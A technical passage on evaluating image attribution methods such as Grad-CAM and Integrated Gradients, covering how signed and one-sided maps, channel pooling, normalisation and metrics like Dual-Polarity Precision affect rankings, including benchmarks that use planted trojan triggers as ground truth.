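RISE gives d a score of 1 because that is the average output over all masks. This test does not work for Grad-CAM, which needs convolutional layers. For Grad-CAM, the evaluator has to check whether the code applies the final ReLU.

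### Three questions a metric can answer

An evaluator may want to know whether a map places relevance correctly, whether it misses anything the model used, and whether it identifies evidence against the target class. One-sided methods can succeed or fail at the first two, but they cannot do the third. A magnitude map may highlight evidence against the class, but it does not distinguish it from evidence for the class.

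The right entry for a one-sided method on counter-evidence is "not applicable". A 0 looks like a failed attempt and a 1 looks like a success, and the choice between them can reorder a whole ranking, as it did for the negative pixels in the network that Brandt and colleagues built from logic gates. When the list of opposing features is fixed, a map without negative values does find 0% of them, but the evaluator knew that before running the test, and a 0 in the table tends to end up in an average. If users need counter-evidence, it is clearer to write that one-sided methods don't qualify for the task.

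### Matching metrics to maps

In the table below, a metric needs sign if its formula treats negative relevance as evidence against the class. Under scale, "order" means only the ranking of features matters, and "proportions" means multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the score. "Yes" means doing so can change the score. Dual-Polarity Precision, a recent metric from Cedro and Chlebus, averages the precision of positive relevance and the precision of negative relevance.

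| Metric | Needs sign? | Needs scale? | Result for a one-sided map | Poor map that games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus, mass accuracy | No | Proportions | 0 to 1 | One bright pixel in the right region |
| Rank accuracy | No | Order | 0 to 1, unstable with many zeros | Fixed blob at the centre |
| Pointing game | No | Highest point only | Hit or miss | Fixed point at the centre |
| Recall on a mosaic | Yes | Proportions | Always 1 | All ones |
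| Specificity on a mosaic | Yes | Proportions | Always 0 | −1 everywhere |
| Accuracy on a mosaic, including TextFocus | Yes | Proportions | Same as precision | One bright pixel on a target-class tile |
| Dual-Polarity Precision | Yes | Proportions | At most 0.5 | One positive pixel inside the mask, one negative pixel outside |
| Recall against known features | Only if the list separates support from counter-evidence | Yes | 0 to 1 | All ones |
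| AUROC against known features | Only if the list separates support from counter-evidence | Order | 0 to 1 | None of the usual ones; all ones scores 0.5 |
| Deletion, insertion, ROAD | No | Order | Depends on how ties break | All ones, if ties follow pixel position |
| Average Drop | No | Yes | 0 to 1 | All ones |
| Sensitivity-n | Yes | Proportions | Lower if counter-evidence exists | None of the usual ones; all ones is undefined |
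| Infidelity | Yes | Yes | Worse if counter-evidence exists | All zeros |

Mosaic recall and specificity are uninformative for one-sided methods, and mosaic accuracy duplicates precision. Of the remaining metrics, a reasonable minimum is one placement metric, one coverage metric and two perturbation metrics, deletion and ROAD. Both perturbation metrics are needed because they score broad and scattered maps so differently that either alone would mostly reflect the shape of the highlighted area.

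### Pairing precision with coverage

Precision should be reported with a coverage measure that falls when a map omits relevant features, which rules out mosaic recall. The available coverage measures depend on what the evaluator knows about the model.

With a hand-built network, the evaluator can score a map against the features that the network uses, with either recall, as Zhang and colleagues did, or AUROC. If those features include counter-evidence, the evaluator needs to take the absolute values of signed maps first. The four-feature model uses a, b and c but not d. The signed map is correct, but its AUROC is only 0.67 because it ranks c below d. The rectified map scores 0.83 and the magnitude map scores 1.

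Evaluators can add a pattern with a known location to ordinary data. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks that respond to a planted trigger pattern, and compares the highest-scoring k% of a map with the trigger's location. It includes fixed visible patterns and invisible ones that differ from image to image. The choice of k limits the possible scores. If a trigger covers 8.2% of the image, selecting 5% of the pixels caps recall at 0.61, and selecting 20% caps precision at 0.41. Both can reach 1 only when k equals the percentage of the image that the trigger covers, and the comparison is then the same as rank accuracy.

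If the evaluator knows nothing about where the evidence is, two options remain. One is to remove every pixel whose relevance is above a threshold and measure how much accuracy falls, as in the completeness metric of Li and colleagues. The other is to report what share of the image holds 90% of the positive relevance. This measures only concentration, but it can show that a map's precision comes from a few pixels.

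Precision and recall are best reported separately. A map with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has the same F1 (0.45) as a map with 0.45 on both, but only the first is good for finding one reliable clue.

### When a blank map wins

Trivial maps provide a baseline for judging a method's score. For example, in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by particular triggers, in a ResNet50. One trojan made the network label almost any image containing a small smiley-face emoji as a bullfrog. They planted four such patch trojans by altering one in every 3,000 training images. Each patch covered 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and all four fooled the network on at least 85% of the images they were meant for.

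Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 images with patches. They scaled the maps to lie between −1 and 1 and measured each map's distance from a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, using the sum of absolute pixel differences. Most methods usually came closer to the mask than a simple edge detector did, but most were almost always further from it than a blank map. Only Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, was frequently closer than the blank map.

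The blank map is wrong by 1 on each of the 4,096 patch pixels and right everywhere else, so its average distance is 0.082 per pixel. Positive relevance on the patch reduces the distance, while relevance anywhere else increases it by the same amount. A one-sided map therefore has a smaller distance than the blank map only if more than half of its relevance lies on the patch. By chance, 8% would lie there, so a map with 40% of its relevance on the patch would be about five times better than chance but still have a larger distance than the blank map.

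This distance counts every negative value as an error, which puts signed maps at a disadvantage. If a photograph of a dog contains the emoji, the dog's face may well be evidence against "bullfrog", and a correct signed map gets a worse score for showing that evidence. Setting the map's negative values to zero can only improve its score.

Losing to the blank map is weaker evidence against a method than it sounds. Casper and colleagues note that a map can be informative without covering the whole patch. But they also point out that a map highlighting a single pixel of the patch and nothing else would have beaten the blank map, which makes it hard to excuse the methods entirely.

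A later version of the paper replaced the distance with the correlation between map and mask, and added a second network, VGG19. Correlation is undefined for a blank map, so the edge detector became the baseline. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the baseline. Saliency, LIME and three others were modestly better than it on average. The edge detector probably scored worse under the distance because its maps are dense and the distance, unlike correlation, depends on a map's overall level.

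The choice of trivial map should depend on the metric. An all-zero map is essential for metrics that measure error, and an all-ones map for those that measure coverage. A fixed blob at the centre suits tests with masks, and a map of random values shows the chance level. All of these maps have to go through the same code as the real ones, including normalisation and tie-breaking, because that code is often the source of an uninformative map's score.

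### Four ways to put signed and one-sided maps together

A comparison that includes both kinds of method needs a conversion. Three common conversions turn signed maps into maps without negative values, and a fourth restores the sign of the one-sided maps. For the four-feature model, suppose a and b lie in the region where support should be, and c and d lie outside it:

| Map | Relevance of a, b, c, d | Precision of positive relevance | ROAD-style score | Correlation with single removals | Infidelity after best rescaling |
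|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed original | 3, 1, −2, 0 | 1 | 5.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Clipped at zero | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 or 5.33 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Absolute values | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.37 | 2.86 |
| Min-max rescaling | 1, 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.80 | 5.33 | 1 | 1.37 |

Clipping negative values to zero is the best choice for placement metrics because it doesn't change the positive values. It favours signed methods whose negative values are wrong, because it removes those errors. It penalises noisy signed methods whose positive and negative values would cancel out if neighbouring pixels were averaged before clipping.

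Taking absolute values is the only conversion that still marks c, so it is the right one for checking coverage, meaning whether a map marks every feature that the model used. It is the worst conversion for every other purpose in the table, because it presents c as support.

Min-max rescaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. This preserves the order of the values, so ROAD and deletion give the same results as before. But it moves the zero point, so d now has a relevance of 0.4, although the model ignores it, and c has none. The rescaled map is exactly proportional to the RISE map for this model. In a large image, rescaling can greatly reduce precision. Suppose a map of 1,000 pixels has a relevance of 1 on the 80 pixels of the object, −1 on one stray pixel, and 0 on the rest. Its precision is 1. Min-max rescaling raises 919 irrelevant pixels to 0.5, and precision falls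 to 0.15. A rectified map of the same object has a minimum of 0, so rescaling leaves it unchanged.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues use this conversion in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a recent comparison of 11 methods on three networks, using ImageNet and ten medical datasets. They rescaled every map to between 0 and 1 before computing any metric. This does not affect four of their six metrics, which depend only on the order of the pixels, but it does affect infidelity. Their version of infidelity adds random noise to the image and compares the change that the map predicts with the actual change in output. For a linear model, the result is the variance of the noise times the sum of squared differences between the map and the model's weights. In the four-feature example, that sum is 0 for the signed map, 4 for the clipped one and 8.32 after min-max rescaling.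 Every irrelevant pixel that rescaling lifts to 0.5 adds another 0.25, whereas an irrelevant pixel in a Grad-CAM map can stay at 0 and add nothing. Kowsar and colleagues average the ranks from all six metrics, so any advantage this gives Grad-CAM carries over into the overall ranking.

If a final ReLU is the only step that removes negative values, leaving it out restores them, so (3, 1, 0, 0) becomes (3, 1, −2, 0) and all the signed metrics apply. This favours one-sided methods that compute good negative values and then discard them. It requires access to the code, because the negative values can't be recovered from the clipped map alone. The scores describe a variant that most users never see, so the table should list it under its own name, such as "Grad-CAM without ReLU".

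### Where the sign disappears unnoticed

Some conversions happen without anyone deciding on them. A colour image gives three relevance values per pixel, and the evaluator has to combine, or pool, them into one. For a pixel with channel values of +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1, the results differ widely:

| Pooling rule | Pixel's relevance |
|---|---|
| Sum | −0.2 |
| Sum, with negative totals set to zero | 0 |
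| Sum of the positive channels | 0.3 |
| Sum of squares | 0.3 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 |

On balance, this pixel counts against the class, but only the plain sum shows this. Four of the other five rules count it as support for the class.

Arras and colleagues required non-negative maps for their comparison on rendered scenes, and noted that researchers don't agree on how to pool channels into one value per pixel. They tried ten pooling rules and reported the best result for each method and metric. Sums of squares, with or without first dropping negative channels, gave the best mass accuracy, and the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy for every method. Their scores for signed methods such as Integrated Gradients therefore apply to one-sided versions of those maps. Squaring also concentrates relevance in the pixels that already have the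 most, which may be part of why it did well on mass accuracy. Grad-CAM's maps are already non-negative with one value per location, so there was no pooling rule to choose.

Quantus is a Python library with dozens of ready-made metrics for attribution maps. The worked example in its *Getting Started* guide compares saliency, computed with absolute values, with Integrated Gradients, which keeps its sign, and sums both over the channels. Anyone who copies the example for their own comparison therefore starts with one unsigned map and one signed map. The guide cautions that normalisation and the choice between signed and unsigned maps can change results considerably, and the software prints a warning about such settings whenever a user sets up a metric, unless the user has switched these warnings off.

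The defaults also differ between metrics. In Quantus, the abs option, which takes absolute values before scoring, is off for Focus and AUC but on for Non-Sensitivity, which checks whether the features with zero relevance are the ones that have no effect on the model. Each default makes sense for its metric, since a feature that lowers the output does have an effect. But a user who passes (3, 1, −2, 0) to both Focus and Non-Sensitivity in effect scores that map with Focus and (3, 1, 2, 0) with Non-Sensitivity, and the results table won't show the difference.

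Tutorial code can have the same effect. In *Tutorial ImageNet Quantification with Quantus.ipynb*, a wrapper function computes saliency with or without absolute values, depending on a setting, then sums the channels and optionally normalises the result. The pixel in the table above would get 0.8 with absolute values, −0.2 without them, and 0.5 under the original saliency rule, and all three results would be called "saliency".

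Some normalisations preserve the sign. Dividing by the largest absolute value, as Fresz and colleagues did, preserves both sign and zero. Another option in Quantus scales each map so that its average squared value is 1, which helps when comparing distances between maps from different methods. But this makes the positive part of a clipped map look stronger. The value for a becomes 1.60 in the signed map but 1.90 in the clipped one, because clipping removes the negative values and so lowers the average square before scaling.

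### Dual-Polarity Precision

Cedro and Chlebus designed Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) because they objected to these conversions. Pooling often turns counter-evidence into support or removes it, and they wanted a metric that grades both signs against a mask:

positive precision = positive relevance inside the mask / all positive relevance

negative precision = negative relevance outside the mask / all negative relevance

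DPP = (positive precision + negative precision) / 2

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero, so a map without negative values gets a negative precision of 0. Its DPP is then half its mass accuracy, so it can't exceed 0.5.

Cedro and Chlebus used the metric to test whether larger networks have better explanations. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks from three families (ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers) on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. For each network they scored 600 maps per method and dataset. These are the ranges of average DPP over the 11 networks:

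| Dataset | Mask's share of the image | Saliency, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | Feature Permutation | Grad-CAM | Chance level for a one-sided map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 0.495–0.503 | 0.478–0.614 | 0.097–0.149 | 0.09 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 0.496–0.504 | 0.453–0.509 | 0.155–0.225 | 0.15 |
| Collapsed lung X-rays | 1.4% | 0.499–0.502 | 0.494–0.502 | 0.007–0.010 | 0.007 |

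Feature Permutation shuffles patches between images and measures how much the model's performance changes. It produces signed maps, and it was the only signed method whose score on the COVID-19 X-rays clearly differed from 0.5.

Readers can learn little from Grad-CAM's low DPP scores about where it put its relevance, because the lack of negative values in its maps was enough to put it last. A perfect one-sided map can get a DPP of at most 0.5, the same as a signed map with random values, whatever the size of the mask. On the cat and dog photographs, the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had a DPP of 0.225 with Grad-CAM and about 0.50 with each of the other four methods. On rank accuracy, which doesn't need negative values, Grad-CAM came first with 0.458, ahead of Feature Permutation with 0.372.

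Cedro and Chlebus recognise the cap of 0.5 and compare Grad-CAM with a separate baseline of 0. That baseline is too low, because a one-sided map with randomly scattered relevance has a positive precision equal to the mask's share of the image, and therefore a DPP of half that share (last column). Grad-CAM was only modestly better than chance on the photographs and practically at chance on the collapsed lungs.

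Saliency scored near 0.5, as signed maps with scattered relevance do, although Cedro and Chlebus describe the method as the magnitude of the gradient, which cannot be negative. The Grad-CAM maps evidently contained no negative values, because relevance of both signs scattered over the image would have brought their scores close to 0.5 as well.

A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret even for signed methods. Negative precision is 1 minus the share of negative relevance inside the mask, so the formula is equivalent to

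DPP = 0.5 + (share of positive relevance inside − share of negative relevance inside) / 2

DPP measures only whether positive and negative relevance lie in different places. A map that puts 90% of its positive and 90% of its negative relevance on the dog in an image clearly locates the dog, but its DPP is 0.5, the same as for noise spread over the whole image. Integrated Gradients often produces such maps, with both signs mixed together on the object.

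DPP is also easy to game because both halves count equally, however little relevance they contain. Adding one faint negative pixel in a corner outside the mask gives a one-sided map a negative precision of nearly 1 and raises its DPP by almost 0.5. This would move Grad-CAM from last place to first on the photographs.

These problems don't affect the paper's comparisons between networks, because each comparison uses a single method, and halving every Grad-CAM score doesn't change their order. Of 90 tests of network size across both metrics, 42 found a significant difference, and the largest network of its family came first in only 11. When comparing methods, it is better to report the two precisions separately, each with its own chance level, and to mark negative precision as not applicable for methods that assign no negative relevance.

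### A common footing or signed metrics

One way to compare all methods fairly is to clip negative values to zero in every map and score only positive relevance. The evaluation then measures the same thing for every method, with the same chance level, and no score is undefined or fixed in advance. This also matches how people use many maps, since they often see only a heatmap of positive relevance.

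The case against clipping is that it hides what signed methods add. A signed method gets no credit for correctly showing that a car counts against "cat", and no penalty for the wrong negative values it produces if it gives neighbouring pixels opposite signs at random, as DeepSHAP did on a hand-built network. A study that clips every map can find that signed methods have no advantage simply because it removed the negative values, where the advantage would be.

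These positions conflict only if the study has to produce a single ranking. Someone choosing a method to locate supporting evidence needs the comparison on clipped maps, and how well a signed method identifies counter-evidence is irrelevant to them. Someone debugging a confusion between two classes needs to know what evidence counted against the correct class, and scores on positive relevance don't measure how well a method shows this. A table with two blocks serves both, as long as nobody averages across them. The first block compares all methods on clipped maps, and the second scores the negative relevance of the signed methods only. Fresz and colleagues came close to this by evaluating their one-sided methods on precision and the others on all metrics.

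Recall and specificity are poor choices for the second block because a useless map can raise either by shifting its balance of positive and negative values. The precision of negative relevance avoids this problem because its chance level is 0.5 for any balance on a mosaic with half its area in the target class. Signed methods with noisy-looking maps should have a second entry for smoothed maps, computed by blurring before clipping, because blurring changed the ranking of methods in experiments by Rao and colleagues.

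### A results table

The table below is an example of such a report for 200 mosaics, with invented numbers. The two methods assign relevance as in the earlier mosaic example. "Random" means values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| | Method A | Method B | All ones | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw maps** | | | | |
| Type | One-sided, rectified | Signed | One-sided | Signed |
| Negative share of relevance | 0% | 48% | 0% | 50% |
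| All-zero maps | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| **All methods, clipped at zero** | | | | |
| Precision of positive relevance (chance 0.50) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area holding 90% of positive relevance | 31% | 9% | 90% | 34% |
| ROAD | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Signed methods only** | | | | |
| Precision of negative relevance (chance 0.50) | n/a | 0.48 | n/a | 0.50 |

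A note under the table should give the settings that could change these numbers:

- Output: logit of the target class
- Baseline for method B: average colour of the training images
- Channel pooling: sum, before clipping
- Normalisation: division by the largest absolute value
- Ties: random order, average of ten runs
- All-zero maps: left out of precision, included in ROAD and deletion
- Classifier: target class among the top five predictions for 91% of the mosaics

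The classifier's accuracy is included because, as Fresz and colleagues point out, a low metric score can mean either a poor explanation of a good model or a faithful explanation of a poor one.

In this example, method B places support better, but it concentrates on a small part of the image and may miss evidence that method A covers. The perturbation metrics give conflicting results, as they often do for broad and scattered maps, so they don't establish which method is better. Method B places negative relevance no better than chance, so users would lose little by hiding it and have no reason to prefer method B for including it.
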